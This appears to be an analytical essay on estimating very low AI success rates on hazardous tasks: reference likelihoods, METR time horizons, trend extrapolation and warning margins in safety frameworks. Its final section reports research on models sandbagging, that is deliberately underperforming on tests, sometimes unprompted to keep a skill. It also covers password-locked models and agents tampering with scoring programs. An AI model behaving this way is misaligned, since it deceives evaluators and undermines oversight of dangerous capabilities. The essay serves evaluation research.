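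The researchers tested each law by fitting it to models trained with less compute and predicting the result for the model trained with the most. On GSM8K, the compute law's error settled at about 10% of −log(pass@k), for both 1 and 100 attempts, once the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. With an error of this size, the estimated success rate is off by a factor of about 1.6 when the true rate is 1%, 4 when it is one in a million, and 8 when it is one in a billion.

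All three laws predicted about equally well. Reference likelihood did slightly better than the others for small k and slightly worse for large k. Its advantage on GSM8K was that its fitted constants barely changed when the fit used only models trained with up to 100,000 times less compute. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues consider this promising for long-range forecasts. But the advantage didn't hold on MATH, where the compute exponent was more stable, and the researchers don't know why.

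The reference law uses the new model's own likelihood as its input rather than compute, so someone must first train the model and score the solutions, or forecast the likelihood too. This can be an advantage when the model already exists. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues prove that the compute law describes models whose developers split compute optimally between parameters and training tokens. A poor split makes a model weaker than expected for its compute, and the model's likelihoods would probably reflect that.

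The fitted limits reflect how Pythia models were trained and shouldn't be taken literally, because a different family of models can easily exceed them. For a single attempt at a GSM8K problem, the compute law has E ≈ 2, which implies that no amount of compute could raise the success rate above 14%. The law for parameters and tokens has E = 3.87, which implies a limit of 2%. GPT-4 scored 92% on the same benchmark, although OpenAI had included some of the benchmark's practice problems in the training data.

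Scoring each reference solution takes one pass through the model, while the GSM8K experiment took about 500 million samples. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues estimate that the samples cost over $112,000. They seem to have calculated this using 320,000 samples per problem instead of the 32,000 given in the text, so the actual cost was probably between $10,000 and $20,000.

These experiments measure ability at harmless mathematics, programming and puzzles, not how often a model gives harmful answers or whether an agent can complete a hazardous task.

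### Many correct solutions

A task usually has many correct solutions, and the model's probability is spread across them. Suppose an answer has 20 places where either of two wordings would work. There are then about a million correct versions, and a model that always succeeds and is equally likely to write any of them gives each one a probability of about one in a million. The likelihood of the reference solution is still a valid lower bound on the model's probability of success, but it is about a million times too low. Different token sequences can also produce the same text. Hu and colleagues note that GPT-4's tokenizer can build the string "123" in at least three ways.

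An evaluator can correct for this by comparing reference likelihood with success rates where both are measurable, as both forecasting experiments did. Let s be the share of the model's successful outputs that match the reference exactly. Then

p = reference likelihood / s

If s stays about the same from one model to the next, p rises in proportion to the reference likelihood. That may be why the relationship held within the Pythia family, whose models share their training data and much of their style. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues say it isn't obvious why the likelihood of a single solution should predict success so well, and they don't settle whether the relationship would hold under heavy optimisation. A model trained to explain its work at greater length, or to use a different method, could succeed more often while giving the reference solution a lower probability.

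If a published exploit was in the training data, the model may memorise it and assign it a high probability. That probability is still a correct lower bound on the model's chance of succeeding at that task, since the model can reproduce the exploit, but it provides little evidence about whether the model can exploit flaws that nobody has written up.

### Probability on wrong answers

A year after the Mirage paper, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues published *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), a study of five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They found that a smooth trend in the correct answer's probability may not be enough to predict accuracy. For example, suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. The model picks that option if the other three have 0.2 each, but picks a wrong one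 if that option has all of the remaining 0.6.

On one science benchmark, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. Dividing by the total probability of the available options reduced that share to 40%. Accuracy was even less predictable. Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem, because a shift of probability between wrong options can change the chosen answer on one question without an opposite change on another to cancel it.

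This objection is much weaker when the model samples its answers. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 succeeds 40% of the time, however it divides the remaining probability among wrong answers. That division does matter if the model always picks its most likely token, or if someone collects many answers and keeps the most common one.

### Reasoning models and agents

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before its answer, and no reference contains that text. Its chance of giving a known answer is an average over all the reasoning it might write:

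P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(answer, given that reasoning)

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training method that treats the pass rate as the likelihood of the correct answer, with the reasoning as a hidden step. An evaluator can estimate this likelihood by sampling several chains of reasoning, calculating the correct answer's probability after each one, and averaging the results.

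*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that taking logarithms of sampled estimates gives a result that is too low on average. Suppose half of the model's reasoning attempts lead to the right answer with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability one in a million. The true rate is the average of the two probabilities, 45%, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives about 0.1%.

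This calculation removes the randomness in the final answer but not in the reasoning, so the evaluator may still have to find a rare event by sampling. If only one chain of thought in 10,000 contains the necessary idea, a hundred samples will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be far too low.

Likelihoods could help show where in its reasoning a model makes progress. In an experiment from *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), researchers interrupted a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on a competition mathematics problem roughly every 1,000 tokens. They made it answer 100 times at each point, so they couldn't detect success rates below 1%. Measuring the likelihood of the known answer at each point would avoid this limit, at least when the model answers without further reasoning.

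*When Should Agents Think?* (2026) applies the measure to individual actions by agents. The researchers removed an agent's later reasoning and calculated how much this lowered the average log-probability per token of a known good action. When the drop was small, the agent could generally still produce the action by itself, though it did so less often as the drop grew. Likelihood can therefore substitute for repeatedly generating the action, which takes more compute, but it is evidence about single steps, not about completing a task.

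Multiplying token probabilities over a whole agent run is much less useful. The product includes only the tokens the agent writes, since its tools supply the rest. Even so, 10,000 tokens with an average probability of 0.99 give a reference likelihood of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. An agent that always succeeds, but by a different solution from the reference, could score this low.

### Who can calculate it, and who writes the reference

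Outside testers often can't calculate the likelihood of a reference solution, because many commercial interfaces don't return the probability of text the user supplies. The developer can calculate it and could share the result without giving anyone access to the model's weights.

A harder problem is that a complete solution to a hazardous task is itself hazardous. The evaluator would have to create or store a working exploit or a weapon recipe, which is what the test is meant to keep out of reach. Exploits for flaws that vendors have already fixed are safer, but they are also more likely to be in the training data. If nobody has completed the task, no reference solution exists.

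Stronger models may supply reference solutions for testing weaker ones. For instance, Claude Mythos Preview's 181 Firefox exploits could be used to check whether successive earlier models assigned steadily higher probabilities to such exploits, even while almost all their own attempts failed. This would directly test whether likelihood gives early warning of a hazardous ability, but only the developer could run the test, and the exploits would need careful protection.

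## Extrapolating across task difficulty and across model generations

A reference likelihood requires a known solution, which may not exist for the tasks that matter most. An evaluator can instead measure how a model's success rate falls as tasks get harder, then extend the curve to a task the model has never completed. Evaluators can also track success rates across several generations of models and extend the trend to the next one, as scaling laws based on likelihood do with training compute.

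### Task length as a scale of difficulty

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe, people typically make about four attempts at each of METR's 228 tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had too little valid data and used an expert's figure instead. An AI agent then makes six runs at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If p is the average success rate on tasks that take a person time t, then

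log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where α reflects the agent's ability and β how fast success falls with length. The length at which p is 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reads the values from METR's data file, gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. These figures describe the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works.

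The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The results therefore measure what agents can do rather than how often a model writes harmful text, but the tasks aren't hazardous.

### Two curves that agree until it matters

Two horizons are enough to fix the whole curve. If h is the 50% horizon and the 80% horizon is a fifth of it, the formula becomes

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^c, with c = log 4/log 5 ≈ 0.86

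because the odds at 80% are 4 to 1. Each tenfold increase in length then divides the odds of success by about 7.

Success need not follow a logistic curve as tasks get longer. Suppose each task's true difficulty is the logarithm of its length plus a random deviation, and the agent solves every task below some level of difficulty. Success then follows a logistic curve if the deviations have a logistic distribution, but a cumulative normal curve, which drops much faster for very long tasks, if they have a normal distribution. The table compares the two curves when both pass through 50% at h and 80% at h/5.

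| Task length | Success rate, logistic curve | Success rate, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × h | 20% | 20% |
| 10 × h | 12% | 11% |
| 100 × h | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 × h | 0.26% | 0.015% |
| 10,000 × h | 4 in 10,000 | 7 in 10 million |

At 10,000 times the 50% horizon, the estimates differ by a factor of about 500. Telling the curves apart at 10 times the horizon, with a 5% chance of error either way, would take about 25,000 independent attempts. At 100 times the horizon it would take only about 1,200, but for Mythos Preview such a task would take a person most of a working year, and METR has no tasks that long. GPT-4, with a horizon of 4 minutes, is a better subject, since 100 times its horizon is less than seven hours. An evaluator could find which curve fits old models and assume it also fits new ones.

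The estimate also depends on the curve's slope. In Metavert's table, the 50% horizon is about 4 times the 80% horizon for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10 times for Claude Opus 4.6. For a task 10,000 times as long as the 50% horizon, the logistic curve gives a success probability of 1.5 in 10,000 for Gemini and 4 in 1,000 for Claude. The normal curve gives 5 in 100 million for Gemini and 4 in 10,000 for Claude. Much of the difference between the models' slopes may be noise, because Nguyen and Fithian found that giving every model the same slope predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures.

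An evaluator who trusts both curves equally should expect a success rate of about 2 in 10,000. This is the ordinary average of the two estimates, and the lower one hardly affects it.

Either curve can also fail because of flawed tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% horizon, partly because a few broken tasks could distort it. Flawed tasks can also distort very low success rates. If one long task in a thousand has a shortcut that the agent always finds, the average success rate can't fall below 1 in 1,000, which is higher than both estimates at 10,000 times the horizon.

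The curve also averages over tasks, so it doesn't give the per-attempt success rate p on any one of them. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An average of 4 in 10,000 on very long tasks might therefore mean that the agent reliably solves one task in 2,500 and none of the others.

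### How firm the horizons are

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used until this autumn. That suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and only five of them have measured human times (METR, 2026). If an agent failed all six runs at each of the 31 tasks, the upper confidence bound on its success rate would be 1.6% if every run were independent, and 9% if the six runs at a task always gave the same result. So even failing every run at the longest tasks couldn't have ruled out a success rate of 1 in 100.

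Several analyses have tested how much the horizons depend on choices in the method:

- METR (2026) corrected a mistake in March that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by more than older ones'. The correction lowered some by up to 20%.
- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The time that horizons take to double changed by less than 10% in every variation.
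- Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in log₂(t) with a flexible curve shared by all the models. For AI agents, difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

An error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizon changes the estimate at 10,000 times the horizon by a factor of about 2 on the logistic curve and 8 to 10 on the normal one. Both changes are small compared with the factor of 500 between the curves. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is more troubling because it is a bend in the scale itself. Nobody knows whether there is another flat stretch among tasks longer than any in the suite.

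A larger objection is that real work differs from test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models internally. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. A horizon 33 times too long would make the logistic estimate of success about 20 times too high for a very long task. Naam acknowledges that some internal tasks may be impossible, which would lower the measured horizons. But METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and breaking into a defended network is messy, so a curve fitted to tidy tasks seems more likely to overestimate success at it than to underestimate it.

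### From one model to the next

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially. They doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR (2026) reports that they rose about sixfold in the nine months after it published the method, or a doubling about every three and a half months.

Cotra's forecast shows how a trend can mislead a careful reader. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66, and she already considered her forecast much too low. METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). Citing The Information, Faisal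 (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra completes tasks that take a person about a working week and that the doubling time is 3.6 months. A working week is close to the 40 hours that Cotra gave a one-in-five chance of being exceeded, though the comparison is loose because the task suite has changed since January.

The two extrapolations can be combined. If a task is 10,000 times as long as the current horizon and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the horizon will reach the task's length in about four years, when both curves give a 50% success rate. After two years, the logistic curve gives 1.9% and the normal curve gives 0.8%. The choice of curve therefore hardly affects the forecast of when the model will succeed half the time, but it does affect how fast the success rate rises at first. The first tenfold rise takes about 14 months on the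 logistic curve, from 4 in 10,000 to 4 in 1,000, and about 5 months on the normal curve, from 7 in 10 million to 7 in a million.

### How much warning a low rate gives

Some benchmark scores have risen much faster. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported scores under 1% for frontier models. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported 2.5% for the best agent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

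The log-odds of the Remote Labor Index score rose by 3.3 in a little over a year, or about 0.27 a month. Suppose they had been rising at that rate all along. Going from 0.1% to 2.5% is a rise of 3.2, so a score of 0.1% could have been measured about a year before the score of 2.5%. This is only an illustration, because the scores are averages over projects of harmless work and the models came from different developers.

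On ARC-AGI-3, the log-odds of success rose by at least 5.5 in eight months, or nearly 0.7 a month, so the odds doubled about every month. At that pace, a success probability of 0.1% would rise to 1% in three and a half months.

The same arithmetic shows how much warning a test of a given size could give. By the rule of three, a test of n attempts will probably detect a success rate of about 3/n. The table gives the time it takes to rise from that rate to 50%, assuming that log-odds increase steadily at each pace and the evaluator tests continuously.

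| Attempts in the test | Rate it would probably detect | Warning at the Remote Labor Index pace | Warning at the ARC-AGI-3 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 4 months | 1.5 months |
| 100 | 3% | 13 months | 5 months |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 22 months | 8.5 months |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 months | 12 months |

Beyond the first row, each tenfold increase in attempts adds eight or nine months of warning at the slower pace and about three and a half at the faster one. At AISI's average of $10 per hacking attempt, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 costs an extra $9,000 per task, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 costs another $90,000. The methods in earlier sections would be valuable if they could provide the longer warning in the later rows at the cost of the earlier ones.

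### When the trend breaks

Extrapolating across model generations assumes a steady trend, but the pace of AI progress seems to have changed within the past year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't fully check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

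If progress doubles in speed, every warning time in the table halves. Someone who fitted a line to data from before October 2025 would expect 22 months of warning and get 11.

A new scaffold or training method may also cause a break on just one kind of task, raising success there while the overall trend stays smooth. An evaluator can't foresee these breaks from a fitted line, but can allow for them by backtesting, which means fitting the line to older models only, predicting the newer models' results, and using the typical error to widen the forecast. But a new generation of models arrives only every few months, so backtesting yields few independent errors.

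### Training an earlier model to show the ability

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, fine-tuned existing models on the task they wanted to forecast. Fine-tuning can lift a small model above chance on a task where it scores no better than chance from a few examples in its prompt. The ability then appears at a smaller model size, and more fine-tuning data lowers that size further.

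They measured this shift with different amounts of data and fitted a formula to the results. Extrapolating the formula to almost no data gives the size at which an ordinary model, prompted with a few examples, should begin to succeed. On standard tests of language, knowledge and mathematics, this method sometimes correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times more compute would have the ability.

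A factor of four in compute may be less than one model generation, so the approach gives little warning. Elicitation usually makes estimates of p ambiguous, but here it is a source of information. To apply the approach to a hazardous task, the evaluator would need many worked solutions and would have to train a model to be more dangerous. The experiments tested harmless abilities, not agents' success at hazardous tasks.

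### Testing effort and delay

Better forecasts help only if somebody runs the tests in time. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this mathematically. They place dangers on a single scale y and let y_t be the level that the most capable model has really reached at time t. The evaluators' estimate ŷ is the highest level that any test has demonstrated. A function r(y) describes how sensitive the tests are at each level. The chance that the estimate is no higher than some level y is then

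F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), taken from y to y_t

If the sensitivity is a constant k, the chance of having detected that a model passed a threshold y* is 1 − exp(−k(y_t − y*)). This chance is zero when the model reaches the threshold and grows only as the model advances beyond it. Reaching a 95% chance of detection takes a further advance of 3/k, with the same 3 as in the rule of three. With k = 2, that advance is 1.5 units, and the estimate is on average 0.5 units too low.

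If evaluators have no tests above a certain level of danger, their estimate cannot rise past that level, and its error grows as fast as the models improve. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting investment between tests near the current estimate and tests of much more severe dangers. In their simulations, competition between developers and uncertainty about the pace of progress both make detection worse.

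The model contains no data, and it rules out small probabilities of success by assuming that an AI model always fails tests above its true level. A real AI model might pass such a test once in 10,000 attempts. If evaluators could measure that rate, they could detect a threshold before the AI model reliably crossed it, and the delay would become negative.

### From benchmark scores to expected damage

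An estimated success rate becomes useful for decisions when someone works out how much harm it implies. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a December 2025 paper from the organisation SaferAI, set out a way to do this and applied it to cyberattacks. They describe an attack as a sequence of steps and model the yearly damage with four factors:

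damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × P(all steps succeed) × damage per success

Experts first estimate the factors for attackers who use little or no AI. They then estimate how each factor would change if a model reached a given score on a benchmark, which gives a mapping from scores to step probabilities. For every factor, they supply a most likely value and a range. A computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and combines the results into a distribution of damage, which gives the chance that damage exceeds, say, $1 billion a year.

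Expected damage is proportional to the success probability, so a tenfold error in the probability causes a tenfold error in the damage. Suppose 1,000 attackers each make 10 attempts a year at a very long task, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $4 million a year with the logistic curve's probability of 4 in 10,000, but $7,000 with the normal curve's 7 in 10 million. If the experts' ranges are all based on the same curve, combining them thousands of times won't reveal the estimate the other curve would give.

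The mapping relies on judgment where data are scarcest, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there are few records of real harm from AI to check it against. But unlike a pass or fail on a benchmark, it requires people to write down the probability they are assuming.

### Warning margins in safety frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks commit them to stronger safeguards when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Companies test models at intervals, so they need to set the warning threshold some margin below the dangerous level.

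The first versions of these safety frameworks tied testing to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 called for tests after every fourfold increase and a further sixfold buffer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of the same year called for tests after any increase of more than twofold. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2024 aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a sixfold buffer lasts about nine months. If growth speeds up to a hundredfold a year, the buffer lasts less than five months.

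Later versions rely more on the results themselves. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets "indicative thresholds" on automated tests, and crossing one suggests a model may have reached a dangerous level. Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests with alert thresholds set below the level of concern. Anthropic's July 2026 policy includes a threshold for the pace of progress. A model reaches it when overall progress is, or is likely to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speed-up is plausibly due to AI (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic has said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment, thinks the company has already met it.

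Murray and colleagues observe that the companies' frameworks set thresholds for capabilities rather than for risk. None of the rules described here uses an estimated success rate too low to observe directly. Anthropic's model card for Claude 3 (2024) came closest. It set a warning line at passing half of a set of autonomy tasks, and counted a 10% success rate on a task as a pass. A model would go from 10% to 50% in about eight months at the slower of the two benchmark paces above, and in about three months at the faster. Starting from 0.1%, it would take about 26 months or 10 months to reach 50%. A line at 0.1% would therefore give more warning, but to apply it evaluators would need thousands of attempts per task or a much better estimator.

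### Models that underperform on purpose

All these extrapolations assume that a model does its best when tested. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could follow an instruction to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while answering harmless ones normally. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke et al., 2024), models read a document warning that good arithmetic scores would lead developers to remove the skill. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%, though nobody had told it to fail. Both experiments used short questions and older models, so they don't show how often today's agents would deliberately fail at hazardous tasks.

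If a model deliberately fails a share s of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the test measures (1 − s)p instead of the true success rate p. A constant s lowers every point by the same factor and leaves the trend intact, but an s that changes between generations can distort it. Suppose the true rate rises from 0.1% to 10%, but the newer model deliberately fails 99% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, while the older model never deliberately fails. Both models score 0.1%, so the evaluator sees no progress.

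Extrapolation can help expose this. If a model matches the trend on harmless tasks but falls far below it on hazardous tasks of similar difficulty, the cause may be refusal, a faulty set-up or deliberate failure. Fine-tuning is a more direct test. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the ability without the password. A model that resisted the fine-tuning might behave differently from these models, which were trained to underperform.

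Cheating produces the opposite error, because an agent that tampers with the scoring program appears to succeed at tasks it can't do. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for signs of cheating in its runs, and several people review the suspicious runs before rescoring them. Deliberate failures are harder to catch this way because they are hidden among a much larger number of honest failures.
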